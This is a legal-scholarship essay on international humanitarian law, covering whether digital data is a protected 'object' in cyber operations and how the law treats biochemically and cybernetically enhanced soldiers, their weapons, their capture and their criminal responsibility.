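Mačák largely agrees with Harrison Dinniss about code but objects to her exclusion of content, some of which has obvious military value. Gary McKinnon, a British hacker, allegedly deleted logs at a US naval weapons station that recorded the location, condition, staffing and battle readiness of ships. The logs are content because they do not make any machine run, but an enemy would gain far more from deleting them than from deleting most of the software on the same computers. Her approach also excludes civilian data such as tax records and stock exchange files.

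Instead of using Harrison Dinniss's distinction, Mačák asks whether a thing can be destroyed, captured or neutralised, and whether an observer could verify that it had been. A bridge meets this test because it is standing, damaged or gone regardless of what anyone believes, while civilian morale has no condition that can be verified in this way. Damage to data can also be verified, even if a skilled intruder can hide it for months.

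He also relies on a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, in which the ICJ held that when states use a general term in a long-lasting treaty, they presumably intend its meaning to change with time. The French and Spanish texts of the Protocol use *bien* where the English uses "object", and several French-speaking legal systems recognise intangible *biens*. This is suggestive at most, because according to the Red Cross commentary the French word, like the English one, means something visible and tangible.

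Mačák rejects an easier way to make malware a military objective, which is to treat data as a military objective that is not an object. Article 52 implies that such objectives exist, because it introduces its test with the words "in so far as objects are concerned". But the other military objectives that are not objects are people, whose status depends on whether they are combatants or take part in the fighting, and it makes no sense to ask this of a database.

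Schmitt's first argument is that states make the law. They had not treated data as an object, and scholars cannot make up for the lack of state practice by showing that the rule would be useful. In 2012 Schmitt admitted that the majority's narrow reading of "attack" might "seem unsatisfactory", but maintained that it was the law as it stood. Mačák replies that the Tallinn experts did not always require state practice. Most of them accepted, without citing any, that a group whose members had met only online could be an organised armed group.

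The other objection is that Mačák's rule would forbid too much. Schmitt compares destroying data without physical consequences to lawful psychological operations, as he does in the dispute over "attacks" and "operations". If all data counted as objects, deleting one harmless e-mail would be an unlawful attack on a civilian object, and Schmitt doubts states would accept this.

Mačák compares the e-mail to a paper letter. An army that burns down a post office used as an enemy outpost may lawfully destroy the letters inside, if the damage is not excessive, and the same would apply to e-mails on a military server. Deliberately destroying a single civilian letter would probably be unlawful, but no army would mount an operation to do so. Mačák thus accepts Schmitt's point about the rule but denies that it matters in practice. It may matter more than Mačák allows, because a state could well want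 to delete thousands of civilian posts that spread the enemy's propaganda.

One of Mačák's examples shows how hard the boundary is to draw. In April 2013 Syrian hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly lost $136 billion. Mačák uses this to show how much damage an operation can do without touching a physical object. But the hackers published a false report and destroyed no data, which is close to the psychological operations that he agrees should stay outside the rules.

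Schmitt's objection applies less to Harrison Dinniss's position, because e-mails and propaganda posts are content rather than code, but her position also leaves out the naval logs. It overlaps with a separate way of protecting civilians, since deleting code usually stops a machine from working. A state that regards loss of function as damage can treat the deletion as an attack on the machine without deciding whether the code is an object. Her argument adds most where a state insists on physical damage, or where the attacker wants to treat the code alone as the target.

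### Where states and the Red Cross stand

By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, but only 11 had addressed whether data is an object, according to *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report by Biggio and Kastelic (2026) for the UN's disarmament research institute. Seven of the 11 treat data as an object, two do not, and two say the question needs more study.

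Israel and Denmark are the two states that reject the idea that data can be an object. Israel gives the same reason as the Tallinn majority, that objects are visible and tangible. Denmark accepts that an operation against data can still be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical things. France, Germany and Costa Rica take the opposite view, as do Austria, in its position of April 2024, and Colombia, in 2025. Austria and Colombia both hold that civilian data is protected unless it becomes a military objective. Costa Rica argues that the law protected civilian records when they were on paper and should still protect them once they are digitized.

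The ICRC has been more cautious than these states about how the law classifies data. In 2019 it called the status of civilian data "unresolved", but said that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would create an important gap. Its examples include medical and biometric data, tax records, bank accounts and election lists. Biggio and Kastelic still describe this as the ICRC's view in 2026.

They also show what the disagreement would mean for a commander. In their scenario, an armed force plans to use malware against a power grid that supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. If the malware is expected to start fires, everyone agrees that the operation is an attack, but only those who treat data as an object count the lost records as civilian damage. If it is expected to delete data without causing physical damage, the operation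 is not an attack under the narrow view. The commander would then still have to take constant care to spare civilians, but would not have to assess proportionality.

Treating data as an object can also require attackers to be more precise, because the military simulations, the servers and the building become separate possible targets. Biggio and Kastelic conclude that Article 57 may oblige the attacker to delete the simulations instead of destroying the building, if this would give a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. Harrison Dinniss had asked about the same choice eleven years earlier.

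Among states that have taken a position, more now support her broader conclusion, that an object need not be tangible, than support the Tallinn majority's view. Her distinction between code and content has not gained acceptance. Biggio and Kastelic list her with Mačák among scholars who read "object" broadly, and none of the state positions they describe depends on that distinction. The data that the ICRC and Costa Rica most want to protect is nearly all content. Pakistan comes closest to her concern with function, since it regards an operation as an attack if it tries to destroy or manipulate data that critical infrastructure needs to work. But that data could just as easily be content, such as a patient database, as code, such as an operating system.

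The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 12*, an exercise on attacks against data, likewise sorts datasets by whether people use them for military purposes, essential civilian services or propaganda. In a later scenario, volunteer hackers erase a country's birth records, the backups and the software that processes requests for documents. ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight*, a trade-press account, reports that the exercise treats this as a prohibited attack on a civilian object, under the reading supported by seven of the eleven published state positions on the status of data. Harrison Dinniss's approach would apply that prohibition to the software but leave the birth records to other rules, even though the hackers also erased the backups that make content easier to replace.

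## Enhanced soldiers under international law

In *Soldier 2.0* (2016), Harrison Dinniss and her colleague Jann Kleffner consider soldiers whose abilities come partly from drugs or machines. They examine how armed forces may use these soldiers and what the forces owe them. They also ask whether the law could treat a person as an object, a category that Harrison Dinniss had argued in 2015 could include code, even though code is intangible.

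They define human enhancement as giving someone an ability beyond the statistically normal range for humans, or beyond what that particular person could do without it. The ability must be part of the body, or come from something so closely worn or connected that it gives a similar advantage. They leave out genetic changes as too speculative and treat three kinds:

- *Biochemical.* Modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, keeps healthy people awake and focused. The American and French armed forces have approved it.
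- *Cybernetic.* A brain-machine interface picks up brain signals through electrodes and turns them into commands, for example to fly a drone.
- *Prosthetic.* This group includes artificial limbs and eyes, and also exoskeletons, which are powered frames that help soldiers carry heavy loads.

The line between enhancement and medicine is hard to draw. Liivoja, in *New Technologies Symposium* (2019), describes two people who end up with the same better-than-average sight after eye surgery, though one started with average sight and the other with poor sight. It is unclear whether both count as enhanced. The 2016 definition would probably include both, but its second half, read literally, would also include ordinary surgery for short sight.

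### When an enhancement is a weapon

Three years earlier, the American philosopher Patrick Lin had raised the question of weapons reviews in *Could Human Enhancement Turn Soldiers Into Weapons That Violate International Law?* (2013). He argued that enhancement could do so, although it usually affects only the user. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner reject the same view, which they attribute to *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013), a longer report on the ethics and law of enhancement.

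Their argument depends on the three terms in Article 36, the treaty rule on weapons reviews. A weapon is something used in combat that can injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. "Means of warfare" is wider and includes the systems and equipment that deliver force in an attack. "Methods of warfare" are the ways armed forces fight, from bombing in general to particular tactics. A soldier on modafinil who fires a rifle is still a person using a weapon, and the offensive capability is in the rifle. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner limit this conclusion to current technology and accept that later devices may make it harder to separate the person from the equipment.

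The enhancement itself may still need a review. A prosthetic arm that fires munitions or works as a stun gun can be a weapon, so reviewers would have to consider the injuries it causes and whether the user can aim it. A brain interface that operates armed drones is a means of warfare because it is part of a weapons system, and the review would have to cover how well the operator controls the drones through it.

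A drug that an army gives its own troops is not a weapon, since it does not injure the enemy. It normally needs no weapons review, and the main legal limits on it come from the soldiers' own rights. But if the army designs its attacks around the drug, for instance by planning operations that require troops to go without sleep, the drug could be part of a method of warfare, which also requires a review. The classification decides only whether the state must carry out a review, not whether the enhancement is lawful.

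Later writers have mostly agreed that the soldier is not a weapon, but some classify certain enhanced soldiers as a "means of warfare". According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?*, Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja would call a soldier a weapon only if technology erased free will and left a remotely controlled body. They do, however, regard a robotically enhanced soldier as a means of warfare once the soldier is integrated with a weapon to any extent. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner apply that label to the interface, not the person.

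Enhancement may also help soldiers follow the law. American officials found that information overload was one cause of a helicopter attack that killed 23 Afghan civilians, and an interface that helps soldiers sort data might prevent such mistakes. An army that had this technology would then have to do more to meet its duty to take feasible precautions. Most states accept that they must use such equipment where feasible if they have it, but not that they must acquire it. However, Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner warn that a drug that permanently suppressed empathy could leave soldiers unable to show compassion to wounded people or prisoners.

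### Weapons designed for enhanced enemies

IHL forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning more than a legitimate military purpose requires. The treaties differ on whether this covers weapons "of a nature to cause" such harm or only those "calculated to cause" it. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner would judge a weapon by its intended design and normal effects. On that view, a weapon designed to stop enhanced soldiers could be lawful even if it would cause unnecessary suffering to an ordinary soldier.

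Their hardest example is a soldier with a brain chip. An enemy army may kill the soldier, but it is less clear that it may overload the chip and cause brain damage. If the chip counts as separate military equipment, the brain damage is incidental, like the injuries of a crew whose tank is hit. The law tolerates worse injuries from anti-tank weapons because destroying a tank brings a greater military advantage. If the chip is part of the soldier, the device used to overload it is a weapon that injures people by damaging their brains.

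States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in the field, partly out of revulsion at permanent blindness, and they might feel the same about brain damage. But if overloading the chip were the only way to counter the threat, the injury might be necessary. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner say the answer depends on the facts.

The 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons protects "unenhanced vision", which it defines as the naked eye or the eye with corrective devices. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner conclude that it would not protect a soldier with an optical implant or telescoping contact lenses. They are unsure whether it would protect eyesight improved by surgery or by night-vision eye drops.

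Yahli Shereshevsky, then a researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, challenged both conclusions in *Are All Soldiers Created Equal?* (2021). Shereshevsky pointed out that enhanced soldiers do not have to identify themselves as enhanced. A weapon meant for them would therefore also hit ordinary soldiers, and soldiers whose enhancements, such as better eyesight, do not reduce pain. This is a serious objection even on Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner's own test, because a weapon's normal effects include its effects on the people it normally hits. The objection is weaker for a signal that overloads brain chips and does nothing to people without them.

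On lasers, Shereshevsky relies on the protocol's purpose, which was to prevent lifelong blindness. The drafters wrote "unenhanced vision" so that armies could still use lasers against optical equipment, and there is no sign that they were thinking of implants. Louise Doswald-Beck, who led the Red Cross campaign for the ban, argued that a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars, so the injury is not incidental. The same seems true of a telescoping contact lens. This reading fits the protocol's purpose better, but the word "unenhanced" counts against it.

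Shereshevsky also points to an uncomfortable precedent for the argument for harsher weapons. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the British military adviser Sir John Ardagh defended expanding bullets on the ground that a "savage" kept charging after ordinary bullets had hit him. Another delegate replied that such enemies were men too and deserved the same treatment as any others. Sharma and Jha (2025) write in *Super Soldiers* that some local forces in the colonial wars did enhance themselves with stimulants and hallucinogens.

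### Captured soldiers

The Third Geneva Convention forbids any coercion of prisoners of war to obtain information. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner conclude that a captor may not give prisoners oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding, to make them trust their interrogators. Captors also may not carry out medical procedures that a prisoner's health does not require, even if the prisoner agrees.

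Sometimes an enhancement may be the best treatment available. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked on a pain vaccine whose effects last thirty days. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think a captor could arguably give such a treatment to a wounded prisoner if it was in the patient's best interests and the captor's authorities had approved it as standard care for their own soldiers. Liivoja doubts that official approval should be decisive. Doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, particularly for rare cancers, and Liivoja would not treat that as the medical experimentation the law bans.

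A prisoner may also depend on a drug that the captor does not have. According to the 2016 article, a prisoner who merely returns to ordinary fitness without the drug has no claim to go home early. But if going without it would cause grave and permanent damage that the camp cannot treat, the captor must transfer the prisoner to a hospital that can.

Harrison Dinniss returned to the problem in her 2018 chapter for *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*, edited by William Boothby. Prisoners do not have to disclose medical information, which makes withdrawal harder to treat. Liivoja reads her as suggesting that the captor might therefore have to send the prisoner home. He is doubtful, because prisoners who withhold information needed for their care may have to accept the consequences.

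The question about sleep deprivation drew the fullest reply. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that sleep deprivation, as British interrogators had used it in Northern Ireland, was inhuman and degrading. The court assesses severity by the circumstances, including the effects on the victim and the victim's health. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner therefore ask whether sleep deprivation is still inhuman if the prisoner has taken modafinil, or a more permanent successor, and suffers much less. They say this "may call into question" the usual classification, at least as to how long and how severely a captor may deprive such a prisoner of sleep.

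Shereshevsky reads them as saying that the treatment would probably not be inhuman, which is a stronger claim than they made. Modafinil is also a weak example, because a captured soldier soon runs out of it and then needs sleep like anyone else. The argument works better for a lasting enhancement. Harrison Dinniss was more cautious in the 2018 chapter. According to Shereshevsky, she warned there that a captor who knows too little about an enhancement may overestimate how much a prisoner can bear.

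Shereshevsky proposes a "one-directional" rule under which captors should take account of a prisoner's particular weaknesses but should never use a prisoner's strengths to justify harsher treatment. Courts already consider age, sex and health when they decide whether treatment is inhuman, nearly always to protect more people.

Shereshevsky accepts that hurting someone who feels less pain seems less wrong. The argument for the rule is that governments would misuse an exception. Interrogators would make mistakes about who was enhanced, and could not measure a prisoner's pain tolerance without illegal tests. They also work in secret. By 2019, Israel had received more than 1,200 complaints about its security service's interrogations since 2001, and none had led to an indictment. The rule also places little burden on captors, since it only denies them methods they may not use on other prisoners.

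Shereshevsky is less certain about proportionality. An enhanced soldier may be a more valuable target, so attacking one could justify more civilian harm. Shereshevsky leans towards giving all soldiers below high command the same weight, except perhaps where an army forms separate units of enhanced troops.

### What a state owes its own enhanced soldiers

Human rights treaties protect every human being, and Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner see no reason why a person with an implant should lose that protection. The European Court of Human Rights has already heard cases from people with a pacemaker or prosthetic forearms. States may restrict many rights more tightly for soldiers than for civilians, but soldiers do not waive all their rights by joining the armed forces.

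Whether a soldier can refuse an enhancement depends largely on whether it is still experimental. An approved drug may become routine, like a vaccine. In 2003 Australia ordered home about forty troops who had refused anthrax vaccinations on their way to the Middle East, but did not discipline them. Other states have punished soldiers for refusing. Even formal consent may mean little in a hierarchy. The US Air Force told pilots in a form that taking the stimulant Dexedrine was voluntary, but that they might be grounded if they refused.

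These cases concern bodily integrity, a person's right to decide what others may do to their body. European human rights law protects it partly through the right to privacy, which a state may limit for a legitimate aim such as national security if the measure is necessary and proportionate. The bans on inhuman treatment and on medical experiments without free consent allow no such exception.

Privacy also covers what an enhancement records. A soldier can take off a helmet camera but not an eye implant, which could film family life at home. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner doubt that a state could ever justify routine recording of that kind. They also ask whether prosecutors could use the footage against the soldier. Courts generally accept compelled video evidence, but they might not accept images that the soldier's brain had helped to process.

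Freedom of thought gives soldiers stronger protection. A state may limit how they express their beliefs, but may never interfere with the beliefs themselves. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed "moral enhancement", which would strengthen the biological basis of altruism and the sense of justice. If a state gave soldiers a drug that stopped them from making their own moral judgements, it might violate this freedom even if they behaved better as a result.

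An implant that filters what a soldier sees could restrict the right to receive information. The soldier could also find it harder to take precautions or weigh civilian harm, because they might not see everyone nearby.

Enhancements raise a question of ownership when soldiers leave the forces. Lin and his co-authors had asked whether veterans should have to give up their enhancements so that they would have no unfair advantage at work. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner point out that a pacemaker belongs to the patient, while an army might reasonably reclaim a prosthetic arm as equipment. Removing a brain implant could cause neurological damage if the brain had adapted to it, and losing an ability that had become part of someone's identity could be traumatic. An army that reclaims a mind-controlled arm with a sense of touch should therefore replace it with something comparable, not a mechanical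 claw.

Enhanced veterans might also face discrimination. The treaties do not mention enhancement, but their lists of protected characteristics are open-ended and could include it. An employer could still refuse to give someone with a recording eye a job handling classified documents.

The 2018 chapter has a section headed "New Human Rights for an Age of Enhancement", but Harrison Dinniss is cautious about new law in her conclusion. As Liivoja reports, she wants lawyers to analyse existing rules before assuming that new technology needs new ones, as she had argued about cyber warfare. Ioana Puscas, who wrote the preceding chapter, calls for stricter regulation. Liivoja agrees with much of Harrison Dinniss's chapter and credits her with showing how technology can help soldiers obey the law.

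### Crimes committed under an enhancement

In 2002, an American pilot in Afghanistan mistook a Canadian firing exercise for a Taliban attack and dropped a bomb that killed four soldiers and wounded eight. Both pilots on the patrol had taken dextroamphetamine and said their superiors had told them to use amphetamines. The Air Force still held them responsible for breaking procedures and the rules of engagement. Medical commentators disagree about whether the drug made the mistake more likely.

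Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner analyse war crimes under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which normally requires intent and knowledge. An enhancement could affect either. If a hacker takes control of a soldier's exoskeleton and makes it attack someone, the soldier has not chosen to act. In 2013 a researcher at the University of Washington moved a colleague's hand from across the campus by sending brain signals over the internet, and the same technique might one day be used to make a soldier pull a trigger. An implant that filters vision could also keep a soldier from knowing that an enemy was wounded and no longer able to fight.

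Free will is harder to assess when the soldier does choose but an enhancement has shaped the choice. Moral enhancement, for example, might make some choices feel repugnant. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner would ask how far the technology interfered with the soldier's ability to understand that the act was unlawful. They expect courts to need psychologists who are familiar with the device.

A soldier who commits a crime while on an enhancement drug might claim intoxication as a defence. The Rome Statute accepts this defence only if the substance destroyed the person's capacity to understand that the conduct was unlawful, or to control it. It excludes people who took the substance voluntarily and knew, or ignored the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime as a result. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner question whether taking a drug can be truly voluntary when a mission or a life may depend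 on it.

They also think the defence could extend by analogy to brain implants, but not to an enhancement that makes the body release more of its own adrenaline, because the substance must come from outside the body. This distinction is odd if both have the same effect on the soldier.

They consider diminished responsibility a more likely argument. It requires only substantial impairment, but it reduces the sentence and does not lead to acquittal.

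The state remains responsible for what its soldiers do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner see a gap for wrongs that require intent, such as genocide. They argue that if the enhancement had destroyed the soldiers' ability to form that intent, it would be impossible to establish the state's breach. A state could then benefit from having damaged its soldiers' judgement. The gap may be smaller than they suggest, because the officials who planned the killings could have had the necessary intent.

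Commanders may find it harder to avoid responsibility. Shereshevsky notes that they are liable for crimes they should have known about, and enhanced soldiers may send them far more information.

### Weapons fired by brain signals

Recent work on brain interfaces returns to the article's first question, which is what a weapons review should examine. In *Means, Methods and Machines*, Mahaseth (2026) asks how Article 36 applies when the instrument is part human and part technology, and also considers enhancement under the biological and chemical weapons treaties. In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) conducts a weapons review of two ways of controlling an armed ground vehicle.

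In the first scenario, the soldier looks through the vehicle's camera, finds a target and imagines pressing a button. The computer recognises the brain signal and the vehicle fires. In the second, the soldier watches a rapid series of images. The soldier's brain reacts to a target about 250 to 500 milliseconds after it appears, before the soldier is aware of it, and that reaction triggers the vehicle to fire. The soldier can disconnect from the system at any time, but does not consciously decide to fire each shot.

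Koecke concludes that in both cases the soldier becomes a means of warfare as part of the weapons system. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner would also require a review, but of the interface. The difference affects what reviewers have to test. Liivoja had pointed out that reviews normally assess a weapon as a device, whereas the performance of a brain-controlled weapon varies with the person connected to it. Testing one soldier might not be enough, and the law sets no minimum number.

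Koecke finds the second system unlawful because the soldier cannot meaningfully control it, and so cannot ensure that its attacks meet the rules on distinction and proportionality. The 2016 article suggests a further problem. If the vehicle killed a civilian, prosecutors would have to show that the soldier meant to fire, even though the vehicle fired before the soldier had consciously decided to. They might have to rely on the soldier's earlier choice to switch the system on.
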